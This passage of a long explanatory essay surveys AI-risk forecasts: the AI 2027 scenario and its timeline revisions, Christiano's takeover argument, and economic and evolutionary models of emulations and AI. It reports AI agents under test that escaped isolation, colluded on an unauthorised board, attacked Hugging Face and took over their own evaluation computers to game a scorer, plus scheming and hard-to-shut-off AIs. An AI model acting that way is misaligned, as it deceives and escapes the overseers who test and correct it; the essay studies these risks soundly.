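If two members change their minds, a 6–4 vote to continue becomes a 6–4 vote to slow down. The close vote is a storytelling choice rather than the output of a model, so it isn't evidence of extreme path-dependence. The vote can matter only because several things have already gone right: the safety team caught Agent-4 scheming, someone leaked the memo, and a body existed with the authority to stop the work. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed.

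Besides the vote, the better outcome requires researchers to find working training methods within about three months, the rival companies to give up their chips, and the Chinese AI to prefer a bargain to a fight. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

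If that is right, the decisions that matter come earlier. Better security in 2026 might have kept China from getting Agent-2 and given OpenBrain a longer lead to use for safety work. In August 2027 Chinese diplomats explore an arms control treaty but make no progress with the Americans. In both endings the committee votes under pressure from these earlier choices. The slowdown ending relieves that pressure mainly by giving one project half the world's AI chips.

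### Where the dates came from

For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, they also had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought that year's advances could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. He also said that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to be right but gives readers a specific hypothesis to examine.

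The forecast of a superhuman coder relied partly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The forecasters estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need and when the trend would reach it. They gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

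In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, all the doublings together take

*T* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at a minute or an hour. AI's current ability therefore hardly affects the predicted date, although it should be the main evidence. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly and that its supporters had given little reason to expect that shape.

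Lifland acknowledged some of the specific errors and revised the model, but he defended superexponential growth. An AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point grow faster than an ordinary exponential. Moving from one-month to two-month tasks may also take fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasons to expect some upward bend, but they don't justify the 10% figure or show that the bend has begun, and the date depends heavily on both.

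Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon full coding automation requires, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and disagreements about superexponential growth still lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extend that trend. This measure is closer to the quantity that drives the scenario, but it depends on productivity estimates that are hard to verify.

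### Reality against the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse guide. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate of the overall pace was about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published them in advance and the result was unflattering.

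Their forecasts changed more than the grades did. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said their estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. He made the change partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the task length he thought automation required from three years to one.

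Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shifted their forecasts further after METR's November report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) converted METR's estimates into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which they placed five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up the AI.

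The 2025 grades cover many quantities, while the November comparison uses only the acceleration of research at one company, so reality can be behind the scenario on most measures and ahead of it on this one. The November result also depends heavily on which figure in METR's range is used. At the bottom of the range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of that increase gives a speed-up of only 1.24, which corresponds to algorithms improving about 1.5 times as fast. The scenario reaches that point in early 2026, so reality would be more than six months behind. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

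### The Hugging Face attack and Christiano's lectures

METR's measurements of how fast AI was improving don't settle whether the systems would turn against their developers. The most discussed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked,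 and were less interested in stealing the answers.

Christiano, who in 2019 had described how people could lose control slowly, made this incident central to his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself. He argued that current training produces systems that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In the July attack, the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thought the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

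His takeover scenario starts with automated AI research, which could compress ten years of progress into one. Within four years there might be billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that he expects such systems to be able to overpower people through hacking, manipulation, new weapons, and control of robots and other infrastructure. Shutting them down would require many people to agree, but the AIs could disrupt the effort, and anyone who gave them up would fall behind those who hadn't. Developers would also struggle to tell how much danger they were in, because they would depend on AI to check other AI.

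Christiano's route to disaster requires less foresight from the machines than the one in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 plans across generations of models, whereas a system that pursues only a high score might seize control of its grading and then try to stop people from undoing that. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz finds the argument sound but lists ways it could fail. The system might take its reward and stop seeking further control, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage. The July attack is good evidence that agents can break rules together in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that they would then fight the people who try to stop them, and most of the danger comes from that step.

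Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with even a president who wanted to stop them unable to do so. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the fastest route, but he still called the risk over the next three years high. He has no quantitative model and said that any number would be a subjective opinion.

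His opinion has also changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) noted that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He had changed his mind because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and because of the METR report. The AI Futures Project revised its dates because of the same report, so the two revisions don't independently confirm each other.

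### The case for slow adoption

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a strong case against this kind of scenario. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

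Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence turns directly into power. What people can do depends on their tools, organisations and legal authority as well as their intelligence, and people with AI tools will be harder to overpower than people without them. A company or an army should give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. In the meantime, engineers can restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off. They conclude that society will have time to find and correct mistakes, and they recommend making institutions resilient rather than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

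In the race ending, nobody dies until people have put Agent-5 in charge of government advice, weapons and factories, all within about two years. If armies and ministries move at their usual speed, this ending could not happen as described. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that fear of China would overcome their caution. Agent-5 also behaves perfectly in each lesser role, so its record would not reveal the danger.

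The two groups later wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* and found that they agreed on more than readers might expect. Both thought that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen.

### What the events of 2026 favour

Evidence from 2026 has favoured *AI 2027*'s account of the pace of AI research. AI companies adopt AI quickly, using their own models as soon as they have them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found. In the scenario, OpenBrain similarly keeps its best systems to itself. Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November.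 This result is harder to dismiss than an exam score because people pay for such work.

The same investigation also found evidence of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had only about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but even if staff had greatly exaggerated, individuals would still have sped up more than the company. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, had argued in January that people were beginning to see the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

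The Hugging Face attack offers evidence for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on isolation and monitoring, which failed during a safety test at OpenAI, a leading company that needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. But people did find out, OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and outside investigators published what had happened within weeks. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano said in October that this and similar events had caused only very small harms. He fears that the same behaviour in far more powerful systems could do irreversible harm, and one contained incident can't show whether the next would be as easy to contain.

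## An economy of emulated brains

In *AI 2027* and Christiano's lectures, the minds that outdo people are trained AI systems. Decades earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers would learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone could build a human-level AI from scratch. Workers would then be as easy to copy as software. Hanson used ordinary economics to work out how this would affect wages, growth and everyone who stayed biological.

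### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides emulation into three capabilities: scanning a preserved brain, interpreting the images to build a database of neurons and their connections, and simulating the model together with a body and some surroundings. If engineers know how each small part responds to its neighbours, running the model should reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain.

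Brain emulation works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer events stop making a difference. An emulator can reproduce a computer chip's logic without tracking the currents inside it, but nobody can predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants guessed that the right level for a brain lay between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. They thought this would require scanning in blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain of about 1.2 litres contains about 10²¹ such blocks, so storing one byte for each would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

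All three capabilities have improved a lot since then, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have produced several complete connectomes (wiring diagrams) of adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and reconstructing the roughly 86 billion of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

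Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and nobody knows how to work out a neuron's function from its structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Work on fruit flies in 2026 shows how much a wiring diagram leaves out. Computing power is no longer the obstacle at this size, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one chip. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a fly brain model to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The brain model came from earlier published research, and Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain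 dynamics* (2026) accepts the earlier model as a genuine whole-brain model, but one with highly simplified neurons.

In September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the code behind them and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, writing, "We have not uploaded flies." Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, found that reflexes still worked after the switch to engineered actuators, but coordination needed stand-ins.

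*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) estimates that a coarse model of a mouse brain is feasible within five years and a primate model in ten. Neither would be enough for Hanson's scenario, in which a copy must keep a particular person's skills and memories. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many combinations of progress in computing, scanning, neuroscience and funding. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

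### Copying and the fall in wages

Hanson asks readers to imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. She agrees if the copy's wages would pay for a life worth living. A lender will advance the price of the copy's hardware if the wages also cover the repayments.

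Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that lawyers earn $100 an hour and an emulated one costs $2 an hour to run, including the loan. Each new copy is very profitable, so people keep making them, which increases competition for legal work. Copying stops only when the wage has fallen to $2 plus whatever the least demanding lawyer insists on keeping for herself. Cheaper hardware lowers the wage further. Other lawyers can't protect their pay by refusing to copy themselves unless they can also stop her from making copies.

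The same thing happens in other trades, because lenders will pay to train an upload wherever wages exceed its costs. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. These uploads would tend to come from people willing to work hard for very little, so copying them would also change which values are common.

Biological humans would have to compete at these wages, even though they need food and housing rather than a share of a computer. Hanson argues that they could live on what they own. Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so anyone with shares, property or loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify their assets, and to save more if they couldn't.

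### Growth measured in weeks

A country can now build machines much faster than it can raise workers, and each extra machine adds less output when there are too few workers to run it. If factories can make workers too, output can double about as fast as factories double the stock of hardware.

Hanson estimated the speed from history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and about 67-fold at the second. If the next transition falls in the same range, the doubling time will drop to between three weeks and three months. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a world of emulations,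 or "ems", he used a doubling time of about a month.

Two ratios are not much to base a forecast on, especially since estimates of prehistoric output are so uncertain. They also don't show that emulation would cause the next transition, or that there will be one. Writing for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but said Hanson's reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson didn't claim to predict every detail. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch noted that the book puts the odds of its forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

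### Korinek and Suh's model of wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a formal model of wages as machines take over human tasks. The paper is about AI, but the model would also apply to emulations that can do those tasks. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so too little of one holds back total output.

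Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in units that make them equally good at an automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

If there is ten times as much capital as labour, people keep this advantage until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks. But wages peak earlier. In one example with strongly complementary tasks, they rise until machines can do about 80% of the work, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, but wages fall when too few of those tasks are left for the number of workers.

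More capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, the economy's capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Their formulas then give these results when a few tasks always remain for people:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
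| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation benefits workers up to a point, beyond which their wages collapse. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

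Emulation resembles full-automation scenarios, since a good copy of a person can do whatever that person can. The main exceptions would be jobs that society reserves for biological humans, such as priest or judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

In their basic model, wages also cannot fall below what one person could earn by doing every task alone. This limit disappears once they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. As machines multiply, each worker has less of that resource to work with, so wages keep falling until investment stops. This version comes closer to Hanson's claim that wages would drop below what a human needs to live.

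The model can also be used to test his growth rate. In the model, output after full automation grows by 18% a year and doubles in a little under four years, because each unit of capital produces only half its own value in a year. For output to double every month with the same saving behaviour, capital would have to produce about 17 times its own value every year. Very fast workers would speed up construction, but it is hard to see how mines and power stations could produce their own value every three weeks.

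The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) weakens the idea that leftover tasks will protect workers. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, people end up in much the same position as Hanson's lawyer. They may keep some supplementary work, but their wages settle at the value of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

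### Copies of one loyal worker

Hanson's copies compete in a market, and each looks after itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that such a market might not last, because groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could outcompete everyone else. He called these groups superorganisms.

A firm could save an emulation's state when it is rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and then delete the copy to free the hardware. Shulman thought this might raise productivity several-fold on tasks that take less than an hour. The firm could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one and delete the others. Most people would object to being deleted, but some would see the next copy as themselves, and others might care more about a shared cause than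 about their own survival. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let emulations that accept deletion outbid the rest for hardware.

Resetting emulations also keeps their loyalties fixed. A government could test one saved emulation exhaustively, staff its army, police and civil service with copies, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its views. If economic output doubled within weeks, a country that allowed this could soon overpower those that banned it.

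It would also have less to fear from war. Shulman imagined a first strike that destroyed the enemy but provoked retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses from the same saved states. Rival superorganisms might also avoid war by enforcing their treaties with joint teams of inspectors, who would be reset regularly so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Either way, a competitive world could turn into a singleton. Shulman thought this made a permanent bad regime more likely but could also prevent the destructive competition that Bostrom feared.

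Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are common in teams but rare in nations because they are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be unable to merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one version of itself will innovate less. He thought contracts could provide most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. In his view, Shulman had shown at most that organisations would become somewhat larger.

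This is a good objection to the idea that one superorganism could run a whole economy, but taking power requires less. Guards and soldiers mostly need to be loyal and good at tasks that someone has already worked out. A regime could reset them every day without losing much innovation, and leave the rest of the economy to emulations that are free to learn.

### Whether humans would keep their property

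People can live on what they own only if the emulations let them keep it. Hanson compares the danger to that of young people refusing to pay for their parents' pensions, or short people deciding one night to kill all the tall ones. He argues that such revolts are rare because the groups live and work together, and because anyone who joins a revolt might be the next victim. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted emulations to use the same institutions as everyone else, and warned against segregating them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

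But short and tall people are about equally able, and every young person expects to grow old. Biological humans, by contrast, would be a small minority living on rents and interest, and uploads would have little need for their work. Humans would also be much slower than uploads. Hanson describes uploads 7 millimetres tall who think and move about 260 times as fast as people do. One of our years would be about 260 years for them, and human property rights would have to survive every change of government and political fashion in that time.

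Shulman's argument raises a further problem for Hanson's case. Short people can't trust one another to stop after the first massacre, but copies of one well-tested emulation might have good reason to trust one another. Hanson's case is much stronger for a varied population of emulations who own property and depend on the same courts, because they would put their own savings at risk by disregarding other people's right to theirs.

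People who own little would need help even if laws remained in force. Hanson suggests taxing emulations and giving the money to those who lose out, though he admits that political systems have often failed to make such deals. He notes that if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Any democracy that let emulations vote would face pressure to repeal the tax.

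Humans could also lose their position without anyone breaking a law. Let *H* be the wealth of humans and *M* the wealth of emulations and the firms they own. Suppose both earn the same return, but humans spend an extra 5% of their wealth each month. After *t* months,

*H*/*M* = (*H*₀/*M*₀)e^(−0.05*t*).

After a year the last factor is e^(−0.6), so the ratio of human to machine wealth has fallen to about 55% of its starting level. If humans began with 90% of all wealth, they would have 83% after one year and 31% after five. The result is the same if humans spend no more than the emulations but earn five percentage points less on their investments each month, perhaps because they react too slowly.

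Humans would not necessarily feel poor. If wealth would otherwise double every month, theirs would still grow more than 2,000-fold in the first year. Factory-made goods would be very cheap for them. But land, energy and political influence are limited, and the richest owners could outbid everyone else. How much humans' falling share would hurt them therefore depends on whether they already own the land and energy they need and whether the law lets them refuse to sell.

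### For whom the outcome would be terminal

A collapse in wages would be fatal for anyone with no savings and no outside help. It might not count as a disaster for humanity as Bostrom defined it in 2013, because emulations are also intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hanson expected most emulations to be glad to exist even when their lives were hard or short, and he compared them to parents who accept the expense of children.

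This assumes that emulations have experiences. Hanson set the question aside by noting that an upload must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. Sandberg and Bostrom also left consciousness out of their analysis. An economist couldn't tell from emulations' output whether they feel anything. If they felt nothing and replaced all biological humans, the result would be what Bostrom called an unconsummated realisation, a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

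Low wages need not be permanent either. Hanson expected the upload era to end when people learned to redesign minds or built human-level AI at a competitive price. The era might feel long to the uploads but take little calendar time. The distribution of property and power at its end, however, could last. If one superorganism with bad aims had taken control by then, it could staff every office with copies that never changed their minds. That would be a shriek, and a terminal failure for emulations as well as humans.

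### If AI arrives first

Hanson's scenario requires AI to be hard to build. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come towards human ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, which implies that the whole distance would take two to four centuries. That estimate now looks much too long. AI systems already do a good share of the freelance jobs in the benchmark Christiano cited, and nobody has yet emulated a fly's brain.

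Brain emulation could still come later, but it would then enter an economy that AI had already changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate path with different bottlenecks, and AI already does much of the tracing of neurons in brain scans.

Most of Hanson's economic analysis depends only on firms being able to copy workers for the price of hardware, which they could also do with sufficiently capable AI. Shulman applied his own argument to AI in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The argument may fit AI better than emulations, because developers already run many copies of one saved model and discard them when a task is over. But copies do not necessarily act together. In July's attack on Hugging Face, many of the agents did not join in.

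The reasons for expecting emulations to respect property apply less well to AI systems. Hanson's uploads remember being human, have friends and relatives who still are, and own things they want to keep. An AI system with no property has no such stake in the law. But if the law doesn't let AI systems own anything, all the income they produce goes to people. The 5% calculation then applies to two groups of humans: those who own the chips and reinvest the profits, and those who live off their savings. Anyone with neither chips nor savings would depend on what governments or owners chose to give them.

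## Evolution among posthuman populations

Copying in Hanson's economy favours the emulations willing to work hardest for the least pay. Bostrom asked what would happen if such competition continued for thousands of generations among minds that could also redesign themselves. He outlined an answer in an appendix to his 2002 paper and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In his account, minds that spend resources on the things we value multiply slightly more slowly than minds that don't, and eventually almost disappear. This can happen without anyone seizing power or giving a machine the wrong goal.

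### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom thought evolution's climb from bacteria to humans was weak evidence for the common belief that the climb will continue, because only creatures produced by such a climb could look back and notice it. Human evolution seems to have stopped only because human generations are so long. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict which traits competition would reward and change themselves before rivals displaced them.

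In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads begin to outsource their mental functions. An upload hires a specialised module for arithmetic because the module does the job better and more cheaply. Later it hires modules for language, then for planning, and finally for decisions about its own life. Some uploads keep all their faculties, but they are less efficient and fall behind. Bostrom thought that consciousness might depend on a mind being organised in a certain way, perhaps a fairly human one. If so, every purchase could make business sense and the result could still be an enormously productive economy in which nobody experiences anything. He allowed that the most efficient arrangement might be a human-like bundle of abilities, in which case conscious minds would remain competitive.

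In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up leisure, art and play. Humans put much effort into music, jokes, sport and conversation. One evolutionary explanation is that these are costly signals, like a peacock's tail: only a healthy and clever individual can be good at them. Minds that could inspect one another's code would have less use for such signals. If the displays no longer bring an advantage, competition favours agents that drop them and work without a break at whatever raises output. Selection might well produce workers who enjoy this, so how bad the outcome is depends partly on whether enjoyment is enough without leisure, art and play.

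Bostrom called agents that keep these valued traits "eudaemonic". His argument needs them to be only slightly less fit than their competitors.

### What one percentage point does

Suppose one lineage grows by 3% per period and everybody else by 2%, because everybody else spends something on leisure. The faster lineage starts with 0.1% of the population. After *t* periods, the ratio of its numbers to everybody else's is

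(0.001/0.999) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*,

which reaches 1 after about 708 periods. That is seven centuries if a period is a year, and just under two years if it is a day.

| Periods elapsed | Faster lineage's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.7% |
| 354 | 3% |
| 500 | 12% |
| 708 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 1,416 | 99.9% |

The slower population has grown about 1.2 million-fold by the time the other overtakes it. Bostrom distinguished two meanings of "outcompeted". A group's share can fall towards zero while its numbers and wealth keep rising, or its numbers and wealth can fall towards zero too. In the first case, the group can still be large and flourishing. But matter and energy are finite, so growth on this scale must stop, and after that the fast growers can expand only at the expense of others. Even if they leave the others alone, the share of resources that goes to what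 we value may be so small that Bostrom would still call the outcome a whimper.

A government could prevent the takeover in this example by taxing the faster lineage just under 1% of its holdings each period. If only one country did this, the lineage would grow elsewhere and that country would fall behind. This is why Bostrom thought that, if eudaemonic agents are less fit and nothing stops their competitors from arising, only a singleton could save them. It could forbid the creation of certain kinds of mind or use taxes and subsidies to change which kinds prosper. He defined "singleton" broadly enough to include a moral code that nearly everyone obeyed and that secured its own survival. Any singleton would have to be in place before the fast growers were strong enough to resist it.

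### Hanson's race to the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled where unrestrained competition might lead as a wave of colonisation spreads through space. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony and launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

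Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony can launch, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones on average. Hanson showed that at the very front of the wave this ratio settles at 1, so a colony there able to launch a million seeds would lose about 999,999 of them on the way. If the ratio were higher, some colonists could give up part of their surplus to advance faster, either by leaving earlier or by flying further before they stopped. Their descendants would reach the unclaimed oases first and become the new front. This continues until no surplus is left.

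Colonies that stay at the front therefore put everything into further colonisation. If a lineage diverts 1% of its seed budget to something it enjoys and otherwise travels like the rest, it founds 0.99 colonies per generation instead of 1, so after 1,000 generations its expected presence at the front is about 0.004% of what it was. Colonies at the front invest heavily in tougher seeds, because when the risk per unit of distance is constant, a million seeds that penetrate twice as far are as effective as a trillion ordinary ones. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

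The lack of visible alien colonisation doesn't confirm the model because, as Hanson acknowledged, nothing astronomers observe is puzzling if star systems almost never give rise to colonisers. He also assumed unchanging technology, and left property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies for later work. Wei Dai, a regular in the same online discussions, objected that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors fairly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said it would take a model to find out.

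The outcome of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are only a few generations, and competition might favour other strategies.

### Hendrycks applies the argument to AI

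Bostrom and Hanson were writing about distant descendants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection would start to shape AI systems much sooner. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He took three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argued that AI systems will meet all of them:

- **Variation:** companies, armies and individuals will want different systems for different jobs.
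- **Retention:** developers build new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones. Even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
- **Differential fitness:** people will copy and imitate some systems more than others.

None of this requires genes. Hendrycks relied on the Price equation, which describes how the average strength of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

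change in average = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] ÷ average *w*.

Here *z* is the strength of the trait in one agent, *w* is the number of successors that agent leaves, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between the agent and its successors. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures how far the trait shifts during copying. The number of generations matters, and Hendrycks thought millions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime.

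He expected the winning traits to be selfish, in the sense that they spread a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off.

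Hendrycks also considered how evolution has produced kindness. Animals return favours, but AIs far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them. Animals also help their kin, but AIs will resemble one another much more than they resemble people. He then considered whether highly intelligent systems would discover morality. This would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI might conclude that replacing humans with digital minds would produce more pleasure from the same resources.

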